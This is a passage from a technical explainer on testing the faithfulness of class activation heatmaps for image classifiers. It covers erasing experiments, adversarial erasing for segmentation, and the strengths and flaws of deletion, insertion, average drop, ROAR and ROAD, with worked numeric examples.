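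Consistency training therefore produces a different network, not a better explanation of the original one. Pillai and colleagues openly assume that Grad-CAM is truthful and describe their aim as tuning the model to be explainable by a given method. This can be a real improvement for a developer, particularly if the new network relies on the hen in both the original and the mirrored photograph and the old one did not.

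The map alone can't establish that the network has come to rely on the object. Heo and colleagues produced their misleading heatmaps with the same kind of penalty. A network trained to show stable heat on the object can satisfy the penalty by relying on the object, but also by shifting the maps of all classes together or by carrying evidence from the background into the cells that lie over the object. Finding out which has occurred requires altering the object and the background separately, for instance by erasing them, and comparing how the scores of the old and new networks change.

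## What happens to the heatmap when part of the image is erased?

Covering part of a photograph removes evidence, whereas recolouring or blurring only distorts it, so the heatmap can't be expected to stay the same everywhere. If a grey square covers a dog's head, any heat that came from the head should disappear. The informative comparison is between the heatmaps from before and after, over the unaltered rest of the picture.

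### What to expect

Suppose an idealised network ends in pooling and one layer of weights, and each heatmap cell depends only on the pixels directly beneath it. Erasing part of the image then changes only the cells under the patch. The rest of the raw map, before any ReLU or rescaling, stays the same whether the patch covers an unhighlighted stretch of sky or the dog's head. Covering the sky barely lowers the score, while covering the head removes everything the head contributed to it.

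The evidence may also be redundant, so that either the head or the body is enough for the answer "dog". If the network adds their values, the body keeps its value when the head is covered, and the smaller sum is still enough. But suppose the layers after the last feature maps pass on only the larger of the two values, which are 10 for the head and 4 for the body. A tiny change to the body would not affect the score, so its gradient is zero, and HiResCAM gives 10 for the head and 0 for the body. With the head covered, the score is 4 and all of it comes from the body, so HiResCAM gives 0 for the head and 4 for the body. The body changes from blank to the hottest region, even though both maps correctly show where the score came from.

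If the heatmap moves when part of the image is erased, that isn't always an error, because the network may now be using other evidence. *Explanation of Face Recognition via Saliency Maps* (2023) shows this with a method that is not a class activation map. When a face mask covers part of the face, the map highlights the area around the eyes, and when sunglasses cover the eyes, it highlights the area around the mouth and nose. A map that still highlighted the hidden eyes would be harder to defend. The example also shows why blank areas in ordinary heatmaps need careful interpretation, since the network may still be able to use a region that contributed nothing this time.

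### A measure of agreement

Let $M_c$ be the raw map of the original image and $M'_c$ the raw map for the same class after erasing, even if the network now prefers another class. Let $V$ be the set of cells that lie wholly outside the erased patch. The mean absolute difference over those cells is

$$D = \frac{1}{|V|} \sum_{(i,j) \in V} \left| M_c(i,j) - M'_c(i,j) \right|.$$

In the earlier example of a grey square over the top left quarter of the image, the maps for "cat" before and after are

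$$\begin{pmatrix} 12 & 2 \\ 0 & -4 \end{pmatrix} \quad \text{and} \quad \begin{pmatrix} 0 & 8 \\ 0 & -4 \end{pmatrix}.$$

The square's edge changed one of the three visible cells by 6 and left the others as they were, so $D$ is 2.

If the network ends in pooling and one layer of weights, this number has a direct meaning. Writing $E$ for the cells outside $V$, the fall in the score is

$$S_c - S'_c = \frac{1}{Z}\sum_{E} (M_c - M'_c) + \frac{1}{Z}\sum_{V} (M_c - M'_c).$$

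Here the score falls by 12/4 − 6/4, or 1.5. Going by the original map, it would have fallen by 3, and the change in the visible cells accounts for the difference. That change can alter the score by at most $D\,|V|/Z$, which here is also 1.5. A small $D$ therefore means that almost all of the drop came from the cells under the patch. If $D$ is large, the original map may have been a poor guide to the effect of erasing, even though it gave each cell's contribution correctly.

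As with other measures of stability, a low $D$ does not prove that the map is faithful. $D$ also depends on the scale of the map, so to compare networks, one can divide $D$ by the average absolute value of each network's original map.

### Rescaling can create a difference

The comparison has to use raw maps because the usual rescaling can change the value shown for a region even when its raw value stays the same. Suppose a dog's head has a raw value of 10 and its body a raw value of 4. Dividing by the maximum makes these 1.0 and 0.4. After someone erases the head, the body still has a raw value of 4, but that is now the maximum, so the rescaled map shows the body at 1.0. $D$ is 0, and the body contributes exactly what it did before, but a reader looking at the rescaled map would think that the network had switched to the body.

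Rescaling can also hide a real change. If covering some of the background halved both values, to 5 and 2, the displayed map of the dog would look the same as before. Dividing both maps by the original map's maximum avoids both problems.

### Wide receptive fields and the edges of the patch

Receptive fields in real networks are wide. A single pixel at the centre of the image can affect 144 of the 196 cells in the VGG16 that Taimeskhanov and colleagues modified, and every cell in ResNet-50. Some change outside the patch is therefore normal, and $D$ alone doesn't distinguish the loss of useful context from a disturbance caused by the patch.

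Erasing part of an image disturbs the network's output from the first layer. *Hide-and-Seek* (Singh and Lee, 2017) distinguishes filters that cover only visible pixels, only hidden pixels, or both. It fills hidden patches with the average colour of the training images, because a filter's output on that colour equals its average output on real pixels. This match holds only on average. For example, a filter that subtracts one pixel from its neighbour gives zero on plain grey, but responds strongly at the border between a grey patch and white snow. Positive and negative responses may cancel across many images, but they don't within a single image, and the ReLU then keeps only the positive ones.

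Other fills also have drawbacks. *Evaluating Feature Attribution Methods in the Image Domain* (2022) notes that constant and random values tend to add sharp detail, which can push an image outside the range the network was trained on and lead to arbitrary outputs. Blurring avoids this but keeps the rough colours, and a brown smudge may still help to identify a dog. The outline of the patch can also reveal what was erased, since a grey hole in the shape of a dog is fairly good evidence of a dog. *Towards Improved Input Masking for Convolutional Neural Networks* (2022) examines this problem.

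The choice of fill can change an experiment's result. *Activation-Deactivation* (2025) shows that it can strongly affect which pixels are sufficient for a prediction. In *Explaining AI-Image Detection* (2026), which tracks the score instead of comparing maps, replacing blur with the average colour turned an advantage for one group of methods into a disadvantage. Testers should compute $D$ with several fills, and repeat the test with a patch of the same shape over the background to see how much the patch itself contributes.

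### How much do real maps change?

Direct measurements of this kind are rare. The clearest comes from Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2019), in *Towards a Unified Evaluation of Explanation Methods without Ground Truth*. They masked the left, right, top and bottom half of each image in turn and recomputed the map for the same class. They then took the L2 distance between the old and new maps over the visible half and divided it by the L2 norm of the whole original map. These are some of the results, where lower means more stable:

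| Network | CAM | Grad-CAM | Guided backpropagation |
|---|---|---|---|
| LeNet | – | 1.302 | 0.473 |
| ResNet-20 | 0.422 | 0.394 | 0.299 |
| ResNet-56 | 0.376 | 0.372 | 0.289 |
| AlexNet | – | 0.442 | 0.359 |
| VGG-16 | – | 0.308 | 0.239 |
| ResNet-50 | 0.290 | 0.308 | 0.258 |
| ResNet-101 | 0.248 | 0.296 | 0.225 |

LeNet, ResNet-20 and ResNet-56 classified the small photographs of CIFAR-10, and the other networks classified objects from PASCAL VOC, a standard collection of photographs showing 20 kinds of object.

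A map that went blank over the visible half would score at most 0.71 on average, so the original CAM's changes of 0.25 to 0.42 are substantial. Grad-CAM scored 1.302 on LeNet, which means that its map of the visible half changed by more than the size of the entire original map. Zhang, Chen and colleagues count both methods among the more robust ones, which is true relative to LIME, whose scores ranged from 1.2 to 6.8. Guided backpropagation did better still, but its maps also barely change when the network's weights are random.

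Some of the measured change may come from rescaling. Zhang, Chen and colleagues mention that the code for CAM rescales its values to between 0 and 1. If they compared the rescaled maps, the dog with raw values of 10 and 4 would score 0.56 when its head was masked, even though the body's raw value had not changed. That score is higher than any CAM result in the table. The ResNet results also suggest that processing affects the scores. On those networks, the raw CAM and Grad-CAM maps differ only by a constant factor, which this measure cancels, so the gaps between their scores, up to 0.048, presumably come from processing such as the ReLU.

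The test was also severe because the VOC images were tight crops around single objects, so each mask usually hid about half of the object. The scores include images whose predicted label changed, so they combine faulty maps with maps that correctly showed the network had switched to other evidence.

More recent work usually doesn't measure how the heatmap changes when part of the image is erased. *A Comparison of Malware Image Transformations Using Grad-CAM and Hybrid Learning Models* compares maps before and after adding random noise to the image. *FAME* (2026) includes faces partly covered by glasses or scarves, and *Region-CAM* (2025) covers parts of objects, but both judge the maps by changes in the network's performance. The direct evidence is therefore limited to ten convolutional networks with half the image missing. We can infer little from it about erasing small patches and nothing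 about vision transformers.

### Erasing the highlighted part to find the rest

Most of the research on erasing and heatmaps aimed to produce better segmentation masks rather than to test heatmaps as explanations. Class activation maps often cover only the most distinctive part of an object, but a segmentation mask needs to cover all of it. In *Object Region Mining with Adversarial Erasing*, Wei, Feng and colleagues (2017) used erasing to find the rest of the object. They trained a classifier, computed its class activation maps, replaced the hottest regions with the average colour and trained the classifier again on the altered images. For a photograph of a dog, the first map highlighted the head and the next one the body. In a picture of several cows, the first map covered the cow on the right, and after that cow was erased, the next map highlighted two more on the left.

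They merged the erased regions into masks and used these to train a segmentation network. The table gives the overlap with the true outlines on PASCAL VOC, in per cent:

| Steps merged | mIoU | Dog | Car | Chair | Background |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 44.9 | 52.4 | 29.2 | 13.6 | 82.6 |
| 2 | 49.5 | 60.0 | 44.2 | 13.0 | 82.2 |
| 3 | 50.9 | 61.6 | 54.5 | 10.3 | 78.5 |
| 4 | 48.8 | 56.5 | 59.0 | 9.6 | 74.4 |

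By the fourth step, little was left of many objects, and the classifier relied on their surroundings instead. Wei and colleagues therefore stopped after three steps. The best number of steps varied by class, however. Results for cars were still improving at the fourth step, while results for chairs got worse from the second.

Each step trains a new classifier, so these maps do not show how one network reacts to a missing head. The body may have mattered little to the original network and become important only when a new one was trained on headless dogs. The experiment does suggest that photographs contain redundant evidence, since the training error rose only from about 0.05 to 0.08 after the first erasure and to 0.15 by the fourth step. Even this is uncertain, because a network can partly memorise its training images, and the shape of the hole may have helped it classify them.

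### Hiding patches at random

Singh and Lee needed only one round of training. They divided each training image into a grid, such as 16 squares of 56 by 56 pixels, and hid each square with a probability of 50%, choosing at random again each time they used the image. In a photo of a dog, the face was often hidden, so the network had to learn from the legs and tail as well. They tested it on whole images.

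To score the maps, Singh and Lee drew a box around the largest highlighted area and counted the box as correct if its intersection over union with the true box was above 50%. With AlexNet, the share of correct boxes for the true class rose from 54.90% to 58.68%, while classification accuracy fell from 60.23% to 58.68%. With GoogLeNet and 32-pixel squares, the share of correct boxes rose from 58.41% to 60.29%, while accuracy fell from 71.95% to 70.70%. Singh and Lee suggest that accuracy fell because the network had not seen complete images and so had not learned to relate some of the parts.

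Random hiding may also encourage the use of context. If a small ball lies entirely within one square, it is hidden half the time during training but the label is still "ball", so the network can reduce its training error by using the grass as a cue. Singh and Lee did not test for this, or check whether their networks' maps were more consistent when part of a test image was missing.

*CAM-Guided Saliency Cutout and Image-Based Malware Classification* (2026) uses the heatmap of an already trained "teacher" network to choose which square of the image to hide from a "student" network. As in adversarial erasing, hiding the hottest square is meant to make the student learn other features, but here the goal is better classification.

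### Making the maps agree

Two methods from 2021 use the relation between the maps directly. Zhang, Gu and colleagues (2021), in *Complementary Patch for Weakly Supervised Semantic Segmentation*, split each image into two copies, where each copy hides exactly the patches that the other one shows. They argue that the maps of the two copies together reveal at least as much of the object as the map of the whole image:

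1. Every patch of the object is visible in one of the copies.
2. A patch that the map highlights in the whole image will therefore be highlighted in one of the copies.
3. With the most distinctive parts hidden, a copy's map may highlight further patches.
4. Each highlighted patch $x$ adds $-\log p(x)$ to the total information, where $p(x)$ is a probability. This is never negative, so additional patches cannot lower the total.

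The second step is the weak one. A network may recognise a brown flank as part of a dog only because the head is next to it. If the copy that shows the flank hides the head, the flank may not be highlighted, and the two maps together would then highlight less of the dog than the original map. The result is therefore a plausible assumption about trained networks, but it isn't guaranteed to hold for all of them.

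During training, a penalty pulls the whole image's map $Y$ towards a weighted average of the copies' maps, $Y_h$ and $Y_{\bar h}$:

$$\left\lVert \lambda Y_h + (1-\lambda) Y_{\bar h} - Y \right\rVert_1,$$

where $\lambda$ is the share of patches visible in the first copy. Rescaling matters here as well. Suppose one copy shows only the dog's head and the other only its body, with $\lambda = 0.5$. If each map is first divided by its own maximum, as the description of the training suggests, both parts have a value of 1.0 in their own copy and 0.5 in the average. The original map, with 1.0 for the head and 0.4 for the body, then has to move towards 0.5 for both. The body gains relative to the head even if neither copy revealed anything new.

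The full method raised the mIoU of the maps from 47.84% to 57.43% on the VOC training images. Zhang, Gu and colleagues predicted no gain if the patches were as large as the image, because one copy would then be the original, or if they were so small that the network could not tell the copies apart. The gain shrank towards both extremes, but only slightly. With about 8,000 tiny patches the mIoU was still 55.79%, so most of the improvement probably came from other parts of the method, such as modules that spread heat between similar pixels. The method also had trouble with small objects, where the heat spilled over the edges.

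*ECS-Net* (Sun, Shi and colleagues, 2021) erases only once. It rescales the map to run from 0 to 1, blurs the image wherever the map exceeds 0.6, and computes a second map with the same weights. It then uses pixels above 0.8 in the second map as labels for training the first map. Like the measure $D$, the method leaves out the erased region because predictions there are unreliable.

Erasing alone raised the mIoU from 47.4% to 48.5%, and using the second map to supervise training raised it to 55.1%. Lowering the cut-off for labels from 0.8 to 0.6 added more wrong labels and reduced the mIoU to 53.8%, while raising the cut-off to 0.9 left too few labels and reduced the mIoU to 54.9%. Some of the new labels may result only from rescaling. The dog's body scores 0.4, so it is not blurred. Once the head is gone, rescaling raises the body's score to 1.0 and it becomes a label, although the network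 responds to it exactly as before. This is harmless if the aim is to outline the dog, but it does not show that the network has detected a new part of it.

### What recent work does instead

Segmentation research has largely moved to vision transformers. *Lightweight Transformer Framework for Weakly Supervised Semantic Segmentation* (2025) describes newer methods that locate objects using tokens and attention, or add knowledge about each class using CLIP, a model trained to match images with text. *Know Your Attention Maps* (2025) still uses masking, but applies it to class-specific tokens.

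Adversarial erasing is still used where objects have no clear edges. Federici, Grahn and colleagues (2026), in *Weakly Supervised Polar Low Segmentation in Sentinel-1 SAR Imagery*, apply it to radar images of polar lows, small but intense storms at high latitudes. No true outlines exist for these storms, so the researchers used ultrasound images of breast lesions to measure how the masks spread into the background. Between the first and fifth rounds of ordinary adversarial erasing, the share of lesion pixels that the masks covered rose from 2.0% to 53.3%, but the share of mask pixels that belonged to a lesion fell from 70.6% to 19.4%.

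Their version lets each new region grow only near earlier ones, and gives later regions less weight when training the segmentation network. It also cuts the same kinds of holes in images without a storm, so that holes don't reveal the label. The best overlap with the lesions rose from 24.3% to 32.7%. Restricting growth accounted for only 2.1 points of this, within the variation between runs, but it mattered more in the fifth round, where it raised the overlap from 16.6% to 26.4%.

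The restriction improves the mask by discarding evidence about the classifier. In one radar image, a later round's classifier responded strongly to an area of land, and the method left it out because it was too far from the storm. Someone checking what that classifier relied on would want to see that area.

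## Does erasing the highlighted region prove that the network relied on it?

A simple way to test a class activation map is to erase the region it highlights and measure how much the class score drops. If the network relied on that region, covering it should lower the score more than covering another part of the image. Many papers that propose a new kind of class activation map support it with a test like this. But the size of the drop also depends on what replaces the erased pixels, the shape of the hole and what evidence for the class remains, so a good result is weaker evidence than it seems.

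### Four common measures

*RISE* (Petsiuk, Das and Saenko, 2018) introduced the deletion and insertion tests in their usual form. Deletion erases the pixels the heatmap marks as hottest first and plots the class probability against the share of the image erased. The score is the area under this curve, and lower is better. Insertion starts from a blank or blurred image and restores the pixels in the same order, so a larger area is better.

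Suppose that a photograph has four equal quarters containing a dog's head, its body, some grass and some sky, and that the heatmap ranks them in that order. The network's probability for "dog" might change as follows:

| Quarters erased | Hottest first | Coolest first |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.9 | 0.9 |
| One | 0.4 | 0.9 |
| Two | 0.1 | 0.8 |
| Three | 0.1 | 0.6 |
| All | 0.1 | 0.1 |

Joining the points with straight lines gives an area of 0.275 for the first order and 0.70 for the second, so the heatmap's ranking does much better than its reverse. If both tests use the same fill, inserting the hottest quarter first produces the same images as deleting the coolest first, but in reverse order, so its area is also 0.70.

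Average drop and average increase come from Chattopadhay, Sarkar and colleagues (2017), in *Grad-CAM++*. Both multiply the image by the heatmap, so that hot regions stay visible and cool ones go dark. If $y$ is the class probability for the full image and $o$ is the probability for the darkened one, the drop for one image is

$$100 \cdot \frac{\max(0,\, y - o)}{y}.$$

A fall in probability from 0.9 to 0.6 is a drop of 33%, and a rise counts as a drop of 0. Average increase is the percentage of images for which the probability rises. A low average drop and a high average increase are supposed to show that the map has kept the parts of the image that the network relies on.

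Deletion and insertion depend only on the order of the pixels, so they do not distinguish a map with values of 100, 99 and 98 from one with values of 100, 1 and 0. All four measures normally use the probability, although the map breaks down the score, so a region can contribute a great deal to the score and hardly affect the curve. For example, if "dog" has a score of 12 and its only rival has 2, erasing a third of the dog's score still leaves a probability above 99.7%.

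### What one result supports

*Toward Deployable Bangla Sign Language Recognition with Expert-Validated Data*, by Saad Ahmed and Md Khalid Syfullah, is a typical example of how researchers use these tests. They trained a small network to recognise 38 hand signs and wanted to know whether it used the hand or the background. On 200 test images they found:

| Measure | Grad-CAM | Grad-CAM++ | Random order |
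|---|---|---|---|
| Deletion (lower is better) | 0.081 | 0.110 | 0.211 |
| Insertion (higher is better) | 0.888 | 0.774 | 0.605 |
| Average drop (lower is better) | 53.71% | 97.40% | – |
| Average increase (higher is better) | 7.50% | 0.50% | – |

They conclude that the network relies on the area the map highlights, and that the map is more than "a plausible-looking overlay". The figures support the narrower claim that, for this network, erasing pixels in Grad-CAM's order lowers the probability faster on average than erasing them at random, so the order isn't arbitrary.

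These results don't show that the highlighted region is the hand, because neither test uses the hand's outline. The paper bases that part of its conclusion on looking at the heatmaps, including eight correctly classified examples that it prints. The averages are also weak evidence about any single image. The network seems to use more than the hottest areas, since darkening the rest of the picture according to the Grad-CAM map lowered the probability by over half on average, though the darkening itself may have disrupted the classification.

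In the random control, deletion and insertion should give about the same area if both use the same fill, because a random order reversed is still random. Poolpol, Detjen and Petersen (2026) removed patches the same way for both tests in *Faithful Faithfulness Evaluations*, a study of breast MRI scans, and got 0.512 and 0.505. Ahmed and Syfullah describe a blurred baseline for both tests, but their figures are 0.211 and 0.605. Their deletion test most likely used a plain colour instead, as the original version by Petsiuk and colleagues did. If so, some of the fall in probability probably came from the network's reaction to the colour.

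Scattered pixels are also a poor comparison for a heatmap that covers one compact area. A better control would erase an equally compact area elsewhere, or use the heatmap from a different photograph. If either had nearly the same effect as the photograph's own heatmap, the result would mostly reflect the shape of the erased area or the usual position of the hand.

### A map without information

Poppi, Cornia and colleagues (2021), in *Revisiting The Evaluation of Class Activation Mapping for Explainability*, built a deliberately useless map called Fake-CAM to expose the weakness of average drop and average increase. It is 1 everywhere except in the top left pixel, where it is 0. These are the results for VGG-16 on the 50,000 ImageNet validation images:

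| Measure | Fake-CAM | Grad-CAM | Score-CAM |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average drop (lower is better) | 0.15 | 66.42 | 26.13 |
| Average increase (higher is better) | 45.51 | 5.92 | 24.75 |
| Deletion (lower is better) | 32.87 | 11.12 | 9.52 |
| Insertion (higher is better) | 35.70 | 19.56 | 47.00 |
| ADCC (higher is better) | 0.01 | 53.52 | 81.66 |

Multiplying an image by Fake-CAM blackens one corner pixel and leaves the rest unchanged. The probability hardly changes, so the average drop is almost zero. The tiny changes are about as likely to be increases as decreases, so the average increase is close to 50%. Fake-CAM has a lower average drop than the real methods on every network Poppi and colleagues tried. On ResNet-101, however, Score-CAM has the higher average increase, 47.93 against 43.98, although they write that Fake-CAM beats the real methods on both measures for every network.

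Deletion scores reveal that Fake-CAM is a bad explanation, because nearly all of its pixels have the same value and the software erases them in an order unrelated to the dog. Insertion scores don't reveal this on VGG-16, where Fake-CAM gets 35.70, well above Grad-CAM's 19.56.

The same bias affects comparisons between real maps, because maps that keep more of the picture visible tend to get a lower average drop. Grad-CAM++ usually produces broader maps than Grad-CAM, and Chattopadhay and colleagues report a lower drop for it on ImageNet, 36.84% against 46.56%. In the sign-language network, Grad-CAM++ produced the more compact maps and had a much higher drop. Ahmed and Syfullah infer that the compact maps leave out context that the network uses. They may be right, but the broader maps would tend to get a lower drop even if they were wrong.

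Average DCC (ADCC), the alternative that Poppi and colleagues propose, combines three quantities on a scale from 0 to 1. Coherency $H$ is the correlation between the original heatmap and the one recomputed after the image has been multiplied by it, rescaled so that perfect agreement is 1. Complexity $K$ is the amount of heat in the map, and $D$ is the average drop. The score is a harmonic mean:

$$\text{ADCC} = 3\left(\frac{1}{H} + \frac{1}{1-K} + \frac{1}{1-D}\right)^{-1}.$$

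Fake-CAM has a complexity of almost 1, so the middle term becomes very large and the score falls to nearly zero. For Grad-CAM on VGG-16, the three components are 0.692, 0.157 and 0.664, which give a score of about 0.535.

This deals with Fake-CAM but not with uninformative maps in general. A fixed blob in the middle of the picture never changes, so its coherency is 1. If its heat and its average drop were both 0.3, it would score 78, slightly above Grad-CAM's 75 on ResNet-50. The formula also penalises any map that covers a large area, even if the network uses the whole scene.

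Some researchers have therefore stopped using average drop and average increase. *SVD-Fusion CAM*, for example, reports deletion and insertion instead, while warning that these are imperfect too. *Fusion-CAM* (Dekdegue, Garouani and colleagues, 2026) still cites all four measures as evidence that its method outperforms earlier ones. But that method weights each of its component maps by multiplying the image by the map and recording the class probability, which is almost the same operation as average drop. Score-CAM does something similar with individual feature maps. Both methods may be good, but a measure that resembles part of a method is not an independent check on it. *For Those Who Believe in Faithfulness* (2026) searches directly for the pixel ranking with the best areas under the insertion and deletion curves. Whether that ranking also explains the prediction depends on whether the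 test is valid.

### Erased images are unfamiliar

A photograph with a grey hole in it is unlike anything in most training sets, and this can sharply reduce a network's accuracy. In *A Benchmark for Interpretability Methods in Deep Neural Networks*, Hooker, Erhan and colleagues (2018) replaced a random 90% of the pixels in ImageNet photographs with the average colour, and the accuracy of a ResNet-50 fell from 76.68% to 0.5%. When they trained new networks on images altered in the same way, accuracy was 63.53%. The remaining tenth of the pixels therefore held most of the information needed to name the object, and the original network failed mainly because it had not been trained on such images.

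The choice of fill can affect the result. Petsiuk and colleagues warn that restoring an oval region onto a plain background may lead the classifier to predict "balloon", so they prefer a blurred background for insertion. For deletion they use a plain colour, because networks are good at recognising things behind a small blur and the aim is "to fool the classifier as quickly as possible". This is an odd aim for a test of what the classifier relied on, since a patch can fool it without removing anything it used.

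Englebert, Cornu and De Vleeschouwer (2022), in *POLY-CAM*, blur the image in both tests but warn that the resulting images still do not resemble natural photographs. They conclude that looking at the map remains the best way to compare methods. But looking at a map shows only whether it seems plausible to a person, while the tests, though flawed, are meant to measure what the network relied on.

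#### Retraining

Hooker and colleagues responded with a test called ROAR, for "remove and retrain". They use the method being tested to rank the pixels of every training and test image, replace the top 10%, 30%, 50%, 70% or 90% with the average colour, and train a new network from scratch on the damaged images. They repeat the training five times to average out chance. Because the new networks have seen such damage in training, the patches themselves should no longer cause errors. If the networks still do badly on damaged test images, the method must have found pixels that held information about the class.

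In the study, plain gradients, integrated gradients and guided backpropagation all did worse than a random choice of pixels, although they had appeared to work when the network was not retrained. Two methods that use the average square or the variance of gradients across noisy copies of the image did much better. The study did not include class activation maps, but *Fine-Grained Neural Network Explanation by Identifying Input Features with Predictive Information* (2021) later ran ROAR on CIFAR-10 and found Grad-CAM among the best methods.

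The trouble with ROAR is that the network it tests is not the one that produced the heatmap. Hooker and colleagues acknowledge this, and *GANMEX* (2020) observes that the procedure indicates how well a method finds the key features of the dataset, as opposed to those of one particular model. The two can differ even in a simple case. Suppose a network has three inputs,

$$x_1 = z + \eta, \qquad x_2 = \eta, \qquad x_3 = \eta,$$

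where the label depends only on $z$ and $\eta$ is noise. A sensible network computes $x_1 - \tfrac{1}{2}x_2 - \tfrac{1}{2}x_3$, which equals $z$ exactly. Neither $x_2$ nor $x_3$ reveals anything about the label by itself, but if we set $x_2$ to 0, the network gets $z + \tfrac{1}{2}\eta$ and starts to make mistakes. It relies on $x_2$ to cancel the noise. A retrained network would simply compute $x_1 - x_3$ and lose nothing, so ROAR would mark $x_2$ as unimportant.

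Much the same may have happened in an experiment that Hooker and colleagues present in ROAR's favour. They made artificial data with 16 inputs, all of which shared a common noise but only four of which carried the signal. When they removed the other 12 inputs first, the original model quickly got worse, while retrained models were unaffected. They conclude that the original model's decline wrongly suggests those inputs mattered. But a model fitted to such data can predict better by using the 12 inputs to subtract the noise. If the original model did this, its decline shows that it relied on them. ROAR is a good test of whether the removed inputs were needed to predict the label, but it doesn't test whether the original model used them.

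#### Realistic filling

Rong, Leemann and colleagues (2022), in *A Consistent and Efficient Evaluation Strategy for Attribution Methods*, found another flaw in ROAR, which is that the shape of the erased area can reveal the correct answer. If the task is to say whether an object is on the left or the right, and the object is erased because a good heatmap highlighted it, a retrained network can still answer correctly from the position of the hole. Accuracy then stays high, so the good heatmap scores poorly. They trained a network only on the outlines of the erased areas in CIFAR-10 images, and it reached almost 80% accuracy, compared with 85% for a network trained on the full images.

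An alternative method, ROAD ("remove and debias"), fills in the erased pixels to hide their removal. It sets each missing pixel to a weighted average of its eight neighbours, with a weight of 1/6 for each of the four that share a side and 1/12 for each of the four diagonal ones. Where neighbours are missing too, the software solves the equations for all the missing pixels together. It then adds a little noise so that a network cannot recognise the fill by its smoothness.

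The new fill made the results far more consistent. Rong and colleagues ranked eight explanation methods by removing the most important pixels first, and again by removing the least important first. With a plain fill, the two rankings were uncorrelated (−0.01 with retraining and 0.01 without). With the new fill, the correlations were 0.61 and 0.58. The rankings with and without retraining also agreed much better, with a correlation of 0.84 or 0.94 depending on which pixels were removed first, so Rong and colleagues dropped the retraining. Without it, ROAD takes about 99% less computing time and tests the original network.

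However, two versions of a test can agree and both be wrong. The eight methods were also all variants of integrated gradients and guided backpropagation, which tend to highlight scattered pixels, and a missing pixel is easy to interpolate when most of its neighbours remain. The highest-scoring 30% of a class activation map, by contrast, is usually one or two large areas. Interpolating across a dog's missing head produces a smooth brown smear, which could still be unlike the images the network was trained on. A more powerful fill might draw a new head, but that would restore the evidence the test was meant to remove.

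#### An advantage for smooth maps

Another objection to both ROAR and ROAD is that their scores depend on the shape of the erased region. *On Pitfalls of RemOve-And-Retrain* (Song, Cha and Seo, 2023) compared two kinds of random erasing on photographs of 200 bird species. Retrained networks were still right 71% of the time when half of each image was erased as scattered pixels, but only 28% of the time when the erased half was a single randomly placed rectangle. Neighbouring pixels resemble each other, so scattered gaps are much easier to fill in than a large hole. Neither pattern contains any information about a network, yet the rectangle counts as a far better explanation by ROAR's standard.

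It follows that blurring a heatmap may improve its result. Song and colleagues prove that processing a map without looking at the image or the network cannot add information about the network. They then blurred the maps from various methods and compared the results before and after:

| Test | Comparisons in which blurring improved the result |
|---|---|
| ROAR | 76 of 81 |
| ROAD | 78 of 81 |

Some of the 81 differences were small, and for Grad-CAM the effect was inconclusive, probably because its maps are already smooth. The bias matters here because that smoothness gives a class activation map an advantage over a method that produces fine-grained maps, whether or not the class activation map is more faithful. *Fine-Grained Neural Network Explanation by Identifying Input Features with Predictive Information* suggested this bias as the reason Grad-CAM scored slightly higher than the paper's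 own method, and found that smoothing that method's maps closed the gap.

### Redundant evidence

So far the danger has been a drop that does not reflect lost evidence. The opposite can happen as well. Suppose that a photograph shows two identical road signs, and that the network's score is the larger of the two responses:

$$S = \max(a, b), \qquad a = b = 5.$$

Covering only the left sign or only the right sign leaves the score at 5, but covering both lowers it to 0. Testing each sign separately would therefore suggest that the network relies on neither. In the sense used here, the network relies on the pair but not on either sign alone, and no list with one number per region can fully express this.

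Deletion tests whether the answer survives without the highlighted evidence. It works better here than separate erasures because it keeps earlier regions covered. If the image has four regions and the heatmap ranks the two signs first, the scores are 5, 5, 0, 0 and 0. If it ranks the left sign first and the right one last, they are 5, 5, 5, 5 and 0, so the test correctly rates the first map as better. Insertion tests whether the highlighted evidence is enough for the answer. Because one sign is enough, both maps get the same perfect result, 0, 5, 5, 5 and 5, and even a map that left out the second sign entirely would lose nothing.

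Retraining makes redundant evidence a bigger problem. Even if the original network had used only the left sign, a new one trained without it could learn to use the right sign, and accuracy would not fall. Hooker and colleagues recognise that accuracy may not fall until every copy of the evidence is gone, so they recommend testing several levels of erasure.

There are too many combinations of regions to erase them all. A map with 14 by 14 cells has 19,110 pairs of cells, and over a million groups of three. People therefore have to choose which groups to erase using what they know about the picture, for example by covering both headlights of a car or both lungs in an X-ray.

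### How the settings change the verdict

Poolpol and colleagues tested how much the fill matters on a vision transformer that sorts breast MRI scans into three groups: no lesion, benign and malignant. Its accuracy was only 57%, and there were 116 test scans. They tried three plain fills. "Black" and "white" lay far outside the range of real intensities, while the third was the lowest intensity in the scan itself. A fourth option, attention masking, prevents the network from using the chosen patches at all, so that nothing has to replace them. These are some of the deletion results (lower is better):

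| Fill | Random order | Grad-CAM | Gradient attention rollout | HiResCAM |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Black | 0.355 | 0.347 | 0.346 | 0.358 |
| Lowest intensity | 0.476 | 0.323 | 0.327 | 0.388 |
| White | 0.409 | 0.332 | 0.342 | 0.383 |
| Attention masking | 0.512 | 0.336 | 0.336 | 0.417 |

Gradient attention rollout is a method for transformers that follows attention through the layers and weights it by gradients. With black patches, no method is clearly better than a random order, and HiResCAM is marginally worse. With attention masking, all three are much better. Someone who had used only black patches could have concluded that Grad-CAM is uninformative about this network.

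The fill changes the ranking of the methods, as Poolpol and colleagues emphasise, but the change from "no better than chance" to "clearly better than chance" is more important. The top two methods, Grad-CAM and gradient attention rollout, have scores that differ by at most 0.010, and their confidence intervals overlap widely.

A map's deletion score can also depend on whether the map is specific to one class, as those in the table are. When Poolpol and colleagues averaged each method's maps over the three classes, using the absolute values of the gradients, Grad-CAM's score rose from 0.336 to 0.475, close to the random order's 0.512. HiResCAM's hardly changed, from 0.417 to 0.421. They made this comparison because some attention methods produce the same map for every class, and judging those maps against class-specific ones would be unfair.

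They also list patch size and the choice between the predicted and the true class as settings that can affect the result, but they did not vary either. Patch size probably matters a good deal, since Song and colleagues found a difference between scattered pixels and a single rectangle. The choice of class must matter whenever the network is wrong. If it mistakes a malignant lesion for a benign one, erasing the evidence for "benign" should lower the probability of the predicted class but may well raise that of the true class.

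Deletion and insertion also do not test whether a map separates one class from a similar one, as *Rethinking Saliency Maps* (2025) points out. Covering a dog lowers the probability of "terrier" whether the map shows what distinguishes a terrier from other dogs or only what makes it a dog.

Studies disagree, which is unsurprising given so many settings. *Explainable artificial intelligence (XAI)* (2025), a survey, shows that ROAR, ROAD, insertion and deletion rank methods differently. All four are said to measure faithfulness, so calling one method "more faithful" than another means little without naming the test and the fill.

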